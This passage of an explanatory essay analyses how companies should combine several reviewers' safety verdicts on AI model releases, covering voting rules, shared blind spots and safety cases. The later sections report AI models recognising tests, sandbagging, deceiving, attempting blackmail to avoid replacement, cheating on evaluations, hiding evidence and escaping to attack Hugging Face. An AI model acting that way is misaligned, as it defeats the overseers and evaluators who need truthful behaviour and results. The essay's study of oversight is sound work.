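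Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. Companies can easily get this wrong when they add reviewers and give each one a veto. If a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a mistaken block, and 1 model in 20 is unsafe, the best rule for three reviewers is to let any one of them block a release. For six reviewers, the best rule is to require four approvals, which releases 1.7% of unsafe models and blocks 1.6% of safe ones. Giving all six a veto would release almost no unsafe models, but it would block 47% of safe ones.

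The "hierarchies" and "polyarchies" of the title are ways to review a project in sequence. In a hierarchy, each level sees only what the level below has approved, and the project needs everyone's approval. Any chain of mandatory sign-offs is therefore a single-veto rule, whether or not the company calls it one. A hierarchy takes less work than a committee. With the example's error rates, an unsafe model would go through an average of 1.2 reviews instead of 3. The drawback for safety reviews is that once the first reviewer blocks the model, nobody learns what the others would have found.

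In a polyarchy, a rejected project moves on to another reviewer, and one approval is enough. No company would choose this as its official rule for dangerous models, but it would get the same result if it could take a blocked model to new evaluators until one approved. With three evaluators to try, it would release 48.8% of unsafe models, even if every evaluator were honest and reasonably good. Fixing the list of reviewers in advance and counting all their verdicts prevents this.

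### Giving some reviewers more weight

A k-of-n rule counts a careful reviewer and a careless one equally. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, prove how to weight them instead, provided that they are independent and the decision-maker knows how often each is right. If a reviewer is right with probability p, the weight should be proportional to

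$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A reviewer who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39, and one who is right 50% of the time gets zero. The 95% reviewer should therefore prevail when two 80% reviewers take the opposite view, but not when three do.

The company adds up the weights of the reviewers who approve, subtracts the weights of those who block, and releases the model if the total is high enough. The required total depends on how common unsafe models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If no set of verdicts could reach it, Nitzan and Paroush's theorem implies that the company needn't consult the reviewers. In the example with 1 unsafe model in 20, even three approvals don't justify a release once a mistaken release is about 1,700 times as bad as a mistaken block. The company then needs better tests or more reviewers.

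The theorem assumes that each reviewer is equally accurate on safe and unsafe models, but the three in the example are not. They seldom raise false alarms, so a block from one of them is stronger evidence than an approval. By the same logarithmic measure, a block should have a weight of 2.08 and an approval 1.50. The theorem also assumes that every reviewer answers yes or no, so it cannot handle inconclusive verdicts, and an approval on conditions has to count as a vote against the release as proposed.

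The main problem with weighted voting is that nobody knows p, the probability that a given reviewer's verdict is right. To measure it, a company would need many models whose true safety it had already established, and few exist. It could plant known dangers in test models and count how many each reviewer finds, but this would give only a rough estimate. Precise weights would therefore make p seem better known than it is. Whoever sets the weights would also have considerable power over the decision, especially if they had already seen the verdicts.

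### Reviewers who look for different dangers

Suppose the three reviewers cover biology, cyber and alignment, with the same error rates as before, and that a model is dangerous only in cyber. The cyber reviewer has a 0.8 chance of blocking it. The other two reviewers have no real danger to find in their areas, so each would block it only by mistake, with a chance of 0.1.

Majority rule does very badly here, stopping the model only 15.4% of the time. It stops the model only if the cyber reviewer catches the danger and at least one colleague raises a false alarm (0.8 × 0.19 = 0.152), or if the cyber reviewer misses it and both colleagues raise false alarms (0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002). The company would do far better to rely on the cyber reviewer alone, who catches the danger 80% of the time.

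Under the single-veto rule, the dangerous model is released only if the cyber reviewer misses the danger and neither colleague raises a false alarm. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162, so the rule stops the model 83.8% of the time. The cyber reviewer catches the danger 80% of the time, and the other 3.8 points come from colleagues' false alarms that happen to block the model. After a false alarm about biology, a company could try to fix the supposed biology problem and still release the model with the cyber danger.

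The single veto still blocks 27.1% of models that are safe in every area. A company can reduce this by using a different rule at each level. For example, it could appoint three independent reviewers for each of the three dangers, let each group decide by majority, and give each group a veto. This arrangement stops a model with one danger 90.2% of the time and blocks only 8.2% of safe models, both better than the rates with one specialist per danger. However, it needs nine reviewers, and if each of them had a veto, they would block 61% of safe models.

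A block in any area of severe danger should be enough to stop a release, even if the reviews in every other area favor it. Within an area, a company with only two or three reviewers should usually let any one of them block if the harm would be severe and irreversible. If it has more reviewers, or could correct the harm after release, it can require several to agree before withholding the model. It is hard to justify requiring all of them to agree.

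In the invented case, only the alignment team and the outside evaluator looked at the same question, so a vote among all four reviewers would give the chief executive a nearly meaningless number.

### Shared blind spots

All of these results depend on reviewers making independent errors, and a shared blind spot makes their errors correlated. Secret ballots don't remove that correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because they can have common causes such as shared evidence or a shared method.

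Suppose that in 10% of unsafe models something hides the danger from every reviewer, and none of them blocks the model. To keep each reviewer's overall detection rate at 0.8, assume that they catch 88.9% of the other unsafe models (0.8 ÷ 0.9), where their errors are still independent. All three then miss the danger in the hidden 10% of cases and in about 0.1% more:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.111)^3 \approx 0.101$$

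The single-veto rule now releases 10.1% of unsafe models, up from 0.8%, even though each reviewer's own record is unchanged. Majority rule releases 13.1%, so the veto's advantage has fallen from 9.6 percentage points to 3.0. The veto still blocks as many safe models as before.

Adding three more reviewers of the same kind would reduce the share of unsafe models released only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while raising the share of safe models blocked from 27% to 47%. The blind spot also makes unanimous approval weaker evidence of safety. If 1 model in 20 is unsafe, three approvals justify release unless a mistaken release is at least about 137 times as bad as a mistaken block, compared with about 1,700 times without the blind spot.

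A model that can recognise tests could create a blind spot shared by several reviewers. Safety tests often take place in artificial settings, with made-up companies, simulated tools and unusually convenient opportunities to misbehave. If a model behaves well whenever it detects such signs, every reviewer who relies on staged tests will see good behaviour, even if they all wrote different scenarios.

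During 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators repeatedly reported that frontier models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test. In some experiments, a model misbehaved more often after researchers altered its internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they conceal serious dangers as a result, and nobody has a reliable figure to replace the 10% above. But recognising a test is more likely to affect the results of alignment reviews, which depend on how the model chooses to behave, than those of a review of whether a classifier blocks dangerous requests.

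A company gains far more from a reviewer who uses a different method than from another with the shared blind spot. Such a reviewer might study records of how employees use the model or examine its internal activity. If one of the three reviewers doesn't share the blind spot and has a detection rate of 0.8, a company using the single-veto rule releases 2.2% of unsafe models instead of 10.1%. If that reviewer's detection rate were only 0.5, the figure would be 5.6%, which is still lower than any number of reviewers with the shared blind spot could achieve.

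A company can look for a shared blind spot by counting how often its reviewers miss the same planted danger. Two reviewers with detection rates of 0.8 would both miss it 4% of the time if they were independent, and 11% of the time if they shared the blind spot in this example. The check works only if the planted dangers are hidden as real ones would be. Planting a fault that the model displays in every test doesn't show how often reviewers would miss faults that disappear during tests.

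*When Consensus Acquits* shows that if a court's judges might all have been captured together, the best rule can be to acquit a defendant when they vote unanimously to convict, but convict when the vote is divided. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an institution that worked this way. When several reviewers with the same tests and the same employer all agree, a company should look for a reason why they might all be wrong, though it shouldn't withhold a model merely because everyone approved it.

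### How a veto can change the verdict

Condorcet, Sah and Stiglitz, and Nitzan and Paroush mostly treat a reviewer's error rates as fixed, whatever the rule. But people who know they hold a veto may behave differently. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows how this could happen on a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the result only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt might therefore reason that, if their vote matters, eleven people have seen something convincing, so the doubt is probably wrong. If enough jurors reason like this, they can convict someone whom many of them believed innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can then produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals.

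Under the single-veto rule, all three reviewers must approve a release. A reviewer who has found a danger is in the same position as the doubting juror, because their block changes the outcome only if both colleagues approve. If each reviewer who finds a danger still approves half the time, trusting the others to stop the model if the danger is real, the effective detection rate falls to 0.4 and the false-alarm rate to 0.05. The single-veto rule then releases 21.6% of unsafe models and blocks 14.3% of safe ones. Both error rates are higher than under a majority rule with honest voting.

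Whether reviewers have reason to do this depends on how much worse a mistaken release is than a mistaken block. With 1 model in 20 unsafe, the three would settle into the behaviour just described if they thought a mistaken release was about six times as bad. If they thought it was more than 48 times as bad, a reviewer who expects the others to vote honestly should block on their own evidence, even knowing that both colleagues approved. The company should prefer a veto to majority rule above the same ratio. So for the most severe dangers, a veto gives a reviewer who shares the company's aims no reason to suppress a finding.

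The threshold rises quickly as a company gives more reviewers a veto. With six reviewers, one who finds a danger must weigh their own evidence against five approvals, and should block only if a mistaken release would be about 4,400 times as bad as a mistaken block. Reviewers may also underestimate the harm or trust their colleagues too much. A reviewer who assumes that colleagues judge independently will give their approvals far too much weight if those colleagues share a blind spot.

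Sah and Stiglitz were more optimistic about strategic behaviour. They showed that, under fairly weak conditions, committee members do best to follow their own evidence whatever the others do. But they compared this only with voting against one's evidence. They did not compare it with ignoring the evidence and always approving, which is the temptation Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe.

People do give in to that temptation to some extent. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), volunteers in groups of three or six each received private information about a question like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well. The volunteers were not specialists with a professional duty to report their findings, so the experiment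 is only weak evidence about how often safety reviewers would vote against their own information.

A different theory suggests that people with vetoes will block too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people who can each take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best, because only one person needs to overestimate the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much.

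When any one reviewer can veto a release, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, just as the most optimistic would if any one reviewer could release the model. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse, and it is why three reviewers with vetoes together block 27.1% of safe models.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. Under it, a reviewer with a veto would yield more often when colleagues saw no danger. That makes some sense if the reviewers all tested for the same thing, used different methods and could correct a mistake later. But it could also lead the only reviewer who had noticed a real problem to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

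Neither argument for deferring applies to a specialist who is the only reviewer to check for a particular danger. Companies should tell their veto-holders this explicitly, because a specialist who sees three approvals from other departments may still feel outvoted.

When several reviewers assess the same question, a company can make strategic verdicts harder by asking each reviewer to write down, before testing begins, what result would lead them to block the release. Each reviewer then submits their finding before seeing anyone else's, and the company applies its rule to the findings. In the invented case, an alignment reviewer who had written "any use of credentials without permission" would find it hard to approve the model without explaining what had changed.

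## Combining reasons and risks, not only verdicts

A combination rule can give a different result when applied to findings than when applied to verdicts, even if the reviewers and their evidence stay the same. Suppose a company will accept a release if the model's dangerous capability is low or its safeguards are strong. Three reviewers judge both points, and the majority decides.

| Reviewer | Is capability low? | Are safeguards strong? | Is release acceptable? |
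|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

The reviewers vote two to one for release. But two of the three think capability is high, and two think the safeguards are weak. Under the company's own test, a model with high capability and weak safeguards should not be released. No reviewer has made a logical mistake. A and B both support the release, but each for a reason that the other two reject.

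### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. In a standard example, a defendant owes damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds that both are true. The second finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. A majority finds that the contract was valid and a majority finds a breach, yet two of the three judges would rule for the defendant.

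The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same trouble. They considered groups of two or more people who answer at least two basic questions and a further question whose answer depends on those two. They asked whether any rule for turning individual answers into group answers could meet four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of logically consistent opinions.
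- **Collective rationality:** the group answers every question, and its answers are consistent with each other.
- **Anonymity:** everyone's opinion counts equally.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

No rule meets all four. The table above proves this for three reviewers. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of reviewers on each side matters, and the same numbers must have the same effect on every question. All three questions split two against one, so the rule must side either with the two every time or with the one every time. If it sides with the two, the group concludes that capability is high, safeguards are weak and release is acceptable; if it sides with the one, the group concludes that capability is low, safeguards are strong and release is unacceptable.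 Both sets of conclusions are contradictory.

A company therefore has to give up one of the conditions. It could let the reviewers vote on the premises, here capability and safeguards, and derive the decision from the results, which gives up systematicity. It could let them vote only on the release, which gives up the requirement that the group answer every question. It could also give up anonymity by letting one person decide. A chief executive who decides alone can always be consistent, but the decision depends on how well that person understands the findings.

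### Deciding by premises or by conclusions

In the example, voting on the premises blocks the release and voting on the conclusion allows it. Suppose each of the three reviewers is right about each premise 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. If a model has high capability and weak safeguards, premise voting blocks it 80.3% of the time and conclusion voting 70.5%. If a model has high capability but strong safeguards, premise voting wrongly blocks it 9.3% of the time and conclusion voting 6.9%. Under an either-or test like this one, premise voting blocks every model that conclusion voting would block, and some others. For a severe danger, blocking more unsafe models is probably worth the extra false alarms.

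Premise voting becomes the more lenient method when a release has to meet several requirements at once. Suppose the company requires secure access controls, reliable monitoring and refusals that hold up under attack. Reviewer A doubts the access controls, B doubts the monitoring and C doubts the refusals. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so under premise voting the company releases the model even though all three reviewers would block it.

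For severe dangers, the safest practice is to work out both results and withhold the model if either is a block. When the results differ, the company also learns what to investigate. In the first example, A and B disagree about capability, and if B persuaded A on that point, A would no longer support the release.

Premise voting also gives reviewers a reason to misreport their findings. Reviewer A wants the release because A believes capability is low. If A falsely reported that the safeguards were strong, that premise would win by two votes to one and the model would be released. Asking for written evidence on each premise makes such misreporting harder.

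Working with premises lets a company give each one to the people who know most about it. OpenAI moved toward this when it separated its reports on capabilities and safeguards. The split works only if both reports concern the same threat. Safeguards that stop a novice may not stop an expert, so finding "high capability" in the hands of experts and "strong safeguards" against novices doesn't show that a release is acceptable.

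### How separate approvals can hide a large total

Probabilities are another kind of finding that a company can lose by looking only at verdicts. Suppose four reviewers each estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe in their own area, and the company's limit is 1%. Each estimate is 0.8%, so all four approve. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

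$$1-(1-0.008)^4 \approx 0.032$$

or about 3.2%. The model is more than three times over the limit, although every reviewer applied the limit correctly. A company that wants to keep the total below 1% could give each of the four areas a limit of 0.25%.

Adding the four numbers gives almost the same answer, because unlikely catastrophes seldom happen together. The sum is also useful when the risks aren't independent, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never be higher than the sum. If all four catastrophes would only ever happen together, that chance would be just 0.8%. Without knowing how the risks are related, the company can say only that it lies between 0.8% and 3.2%.

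This arithmetic is valid only if the estimates cover the same snapshot, release plan and period, and describe harm of similar severity. A risk of 0.8% a year, for example, is different from a risk of 0.8% over the model's lifetime. Ziosi and colleagues note that an international guide to writing safety standards defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people. A 0.8% chance of a hundred deaths and a 0.8% chance of a million deaths add up to about a 1.6% chance of some disaster, but that total leaves out the most important difference, which is that one disaster would kill ten thousand times as many people as the other.

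Each estimate also has to allow for what the other reviewers found. Suppose the biology reviewer's 0.8% assumes that monitoring will catch misuse, and that the risk without monitoring would be 10%. If the cyber reviewer sees a 5% chance that the model can get past the monitoring, the biology risk becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.8\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 1.26\%$$

The biology area now exceeds the limit by itself, and neither reviewer would have reported this.

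Some risks may not be covered by any review. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse, automated AI research and misalignment, but not harm from combinations of them, such as when a person misuses a model that is also pursuing aims of its own. The framework also leaves out honest mistakes by the model and harm that emerges when many AI agents interact. If any of these omitted risks is substantial, adding up the risks in the covered areas will underestimate the total.

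OpenAI's first framework set a model's overall risk at the highest level it had reached in any single area, rather than adding risks across areas. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, welcomed this rule. The rule prevents good results in one area from offsetting bad results in another, but it treats a model with four moderate risks the same as a model with one.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can estimate these probabilities well. There have been no AI catastrophes of the relevant kind to count, and there is no agreed way to convert test results into probabilities. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of arguments for a model's safety. It wrote that such an argument should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but declined to propose a target or give any bounds. Barrett and colleagues considered scoring the strength of DeepMind's evidence numerically, but reported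 no scores in their main text because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for publishing estimates anyway, even if they are as wide as 0.1% to 1%. It predicts that the first attempts will be noisy and later ones will improve, as they did in the nuclear industry. AI estimates may improve more slowly, however, because AI developers replace their models every few months, while nuclear engineers can study the failure rates of pumps and valves that change little from year to year.

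Even rough risk estimates can be useful. If each of the four areas has a risk between 0.1% and 1%, the total is between about 0.4% and 3.9%. Because that range includes values above and below a 1% limit, the company can't claim that the model is within the limit, though four separate approvals could easily have given that impression. The estimates are best used to test the approvals in this way and to find the area that contributes most to the total. They are too weak for a total of 0.9% to justify a release.

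### When an approval lapses

An approval covers one snapshot, so a change made to satisfy one reviewer can invalidate another's approval. Suppose the company in the invented case retrains its model to stop it using credentials without permission. The alignment team tests the new snapshot and approves it. But the retraining might also have weakened the model's refusals, which were part of the basis for the cyber team's approval. The company would then have the approvals it needed, but for two different snapshots. Training can improve one behaviour and worsen another, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

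Repairs can often undo other approvals even if each repair is unlikely to undo any particular one. If a repair has a one-in-five chance of undoing each of three other approvals, and these chances are independent, it has a 49% chance of undoing at least one. These figures are only illustrative, but with odds like these, a company can go through several rounds of repairs without ever having a model that every reviewer approves.

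Some repairs disrupt other reviewers' approvals less than others. Restricting access leaves the model unchanged and usually reduces the other risks too. A new output filter also leaves the model's abilities unchanged, but it could interfere with monitoring that another reviewer relies on. Retraining can change almost anything the model does, so it puts every approval that depends on the model's behaviour in doubt. A company can save work by making all its repairs together, freezing the result as the release candidate and repeating the decisive tests on that version. Reviewers can help by naming those tests when they first approve the model.

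Companies sometimes deliberately apply an old finding to a new model. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a Google DeepMind model stays below an early-warning threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will also stay below the danger level. The reviewers object that the company is working to improve some of the abilities in question. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, makes a product more useful but could also help a model recognise a test. The reviewers want developers to explain what behaviour would show that an earlier finding no longer held.

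An approval can also lapse even if the model stays the same. If a reviewer approved it on the assumption that attackers lacked a certain tool, and someone publishes that tool, the approval has lost part of its basis.

### What a verdict must state

A verdict of only "approve" or "block" leaves out most of what the decision-maker needs to avoid these mistakes. A usable verdict has seven parts, which the table below shows for the alignment team in the invented case. The table adds some invented details.

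| Part of the verdict | The alignment team's answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model keep to what its user has authorised when it works as an agent? |
| Snapshot | The third release candidate, with its standard tools and without live monitoring |
| Evidence | 400 test runs; the model used credentials without permission in 9 |
| Assumptions | Customers will give the model similar tools, and it behaved as it would outside a test |
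| Confidence | High that the behaviour is real; low on how often customers would see it |
| Conditions | The team knows of none that would make this snapshot acceptable |
| What would change the verdict | A later snapshot with no unauthorised use in 1,000 new runs |

The company can tell which verdicts are comparable from the question each reviewer answered and the model snapshot they reviewed. It can use the reviewers' evidence to check whether they relied on the same tests. When a verdict depends on several premises, the reviewer should judge each one separately, so that the company can see whether people who agree on a release also agree on the reasons.

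One reviewer's finding can undermine another's by contradicting its assumptions. The alignment team tested the model without live monitoring, so the chief executive could reasonably ask whether monitoring would help. The team's verdict to block release leaves that question open and is not a finding that monitoring fails.

Confidence is more useful when reviewers attach it to particular claims. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't give an overall level of confidence should at least identify the weakest parts of its argument. Reviewers inside a company could do this too.

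The last part stops a disagreement from going on indefinitely. If a later snapshot completed 1,000 runs without any unauthorised use, the team could be 95% confident that the rate in such tests was below about 0.3%, compared with the 2.25% it had measured. The team has to judge separately whether 0.3% is low enough, and it did so in advance by setting the number of runs. The result would still depend on the assumption that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

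### Joining the findings in a safety case

Even with complete verdicts, someone has to work out what they imply together. A safety case combines the findings into a single argument for the release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as an option for AI developers.

The author begins with a top-level claim, such as "selling this snapshot to vetted customers will not cause severe harm", then divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from one claim to the next. If nobody can answer a defeater, it has to remain in the document as an accepted risk, with an explanation of why it is acceptable.

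In the invented case, the top-level claim would need at least three supporting claims. The biology team's finding supports the first, that the model gives novices little help with weapons. The cyber team's finding supports the second, that vetting keeps attackers away from the model. The third might be that the model stays within its authorisation, but the alignment team's test runs contradict it. The author could replace it with the claim that monitoring would stop unauthorised actions before they did harm, but none of the four reviewers tested that. The top-level claim therefore lacks part of its support, which the two approvals can't provide.

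A safety case can also show that some findings depend on others. The evaluator Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. As Mowshowitz reports, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims rest on nobody having seen subversion, so both would be much weaker if a model could hide its reasoning. A vote would not reflect this dependence. If Apollo confirmed the first three claims and rejected the fourth, the vote would favour OpenAI by three to one.

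### The Google DeepMind safety case

Barrett and colleagues tested how well such an argument holds up under outside review. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company, which addressed the risk of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

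Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, which let them find specific faults. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory that staff might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant a small research group or all of Google, which has around 185,000 employees.

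The reviewers also challenged the link between the two abilities and severe harm. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding their actions. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and nobody had needed to hide anything. The reviewers also cite a faulty software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. That example is weaker because the loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers had adopted as a measure of severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure is enough to cast doubt on the assumption.

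The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini performed poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The reviewers concluded that tests of a model's outward behaviour could not by themselves provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision.

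DeepMind's argument has the same either-or form as the example at the start of this section. One reader could accept it because they think the model lacks stealth, and another because they think it lacks situational awareness, even if most readers reject each claim. Barrett and colleagues list the either-or structure as one of the ways the case departs from the method they used. An author can avoid the problem by arguing for each claim separately and stating which one the decision relies on.

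The review doesn't show that DeepMind made a bad decision. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have evidence it did not publish. Their work took about four person-months, while OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra roughly a month after the previous model. To fit a schedule like that, a review of this size would have to begin well before a release candidate exists or start from a safety case that the company keeps up to date.

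### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

On 28 September 2026, the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published its own guidelines for safety cases, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because models become complex in new ways as their abilities grow.

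Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone from outside the training team must write a dissent report that identifies flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

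The dissent report is probably the most useful of these measures for combining reviews. Whoever writes a safety case wants it to succeed, and can leave out an objection more easily than a committee can ignore a colleague who blocks the release. Requiring someone to write the opposing argument puts the objection in front of the people who can veto the release. The report's value depends on who writes it, since a junior colleague whose promotion depends on the training team may not look very hard for flaws.

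The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. A release therefore needs its own justification. In November, OpenAI wrote that at each stage it judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. That is the right question for a release, though "sufficient" remains undefined.

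Critics doubt that any list of safeguards can be complete. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the whole plan would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the habit of listing risks and answering each in turn, because a very capable model might do something nobody had listed. OpenAI's experience partly supports him, since the company did not foresee that its models would break out and attack Hugging Face.

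Barrett and colleagues warn that a company can produce a safety case to satisfy a requirement without its leaders understanding the risks any better. A long document may make this worse if executives read only the top-level claim, from which they learn little more than they would from a verdict. One simple check is to ask the final decision-maker to name the weakest step in the argument before signing.

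A safety case also can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Its author can argue that the remaining risk is below a limit, but someone else has to set that limit, and should do so before the author knows how low the risk is.

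## What weight the findings of outside evaluators and auditors carry

Outside evaluators can expose weak steps in a company's safety argument, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's, but they seldom have formal power over a release. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer alone decided what the evaluators' findings meant for its model.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

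Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a safety report called a system card. According to the card, the company hired Apollo Research to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo tested an early snapshot of the model for its willingness and ability to deceive people and sabotage its developers' plans.

Apollo found that the snapshot used deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally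 or externally".

Anthropic's own staff had seen much the same behaviour, so they agreed with Apollo on most of the facts but interpreted them differently. Anthropic blamed most of the behaviour on a known fault: the snapshot was too ready to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used an ordinary assistant's prompt. Anthropic added that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk hard to judge.

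These objections are fair if the tests are meant to predict everyday behaviour. They are weaker as reasons to discount the danger, because any customer can write a reckless system prompt. Anthropic itself called the increase over its previous model highly concerning.

The company then put the model through several more rounds of training. It restored a dataset it had accidentally left out, and concluded that the new version was about as cautious as earlier models when instructed to do harm. The company therefore released a later version than the one Apollo had warned against.

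At launch, however, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Another result in the system card gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values, and did so more often than earlier models. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to improve its chances of survival, so the figure doesn't prove that the repair failed. Running Apollo's tests again would have been a much better check.

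In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one critic found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received its advice and did not bring Apollo back for the final version. The same critic thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps against them. Apollo may have done some further testing after the release, since a pilot risk report from Anthropic (2025) has an appendix on an Apollo evaluation.

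Apollo's block had in effect become a condition, and Anthropic decided for itself that it had met the condition.

A later review had a better arrangement for follow-up because it left the reviewer to judge whether further changes mattered. METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the content of the second version, and committed to publishing a new review if any other changes materially affected its opinions.

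### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR couldn't get a reliable figure because the model cheated in more of its runs than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

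| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. The standard method marks every cheating attempt as a failure. This makes sense for estimating how much honest work the model can do, but it could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to solve it properly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the upper bound of that estimate's interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

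METR didn't treat any of the figures as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusions may well be right, but METR's agreement with OpenAI was less independent than it looks, because part of the evidence came from OpenAI.

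METR's tests of Sol focused on capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It did not conclude that Sol was well aligned. It noted that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that in incidents OpenAI had reported, the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence.

METR found this reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect and report such faults, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The argument has some force, but catching clumsy deception is only weak evidence that a company would catch skilful deception. METR also credited OpenAI for its extensive monitoring of internal use. The following month, an OpenAI model that nobody was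 monitoring escaped and helped break into Hugging Face.

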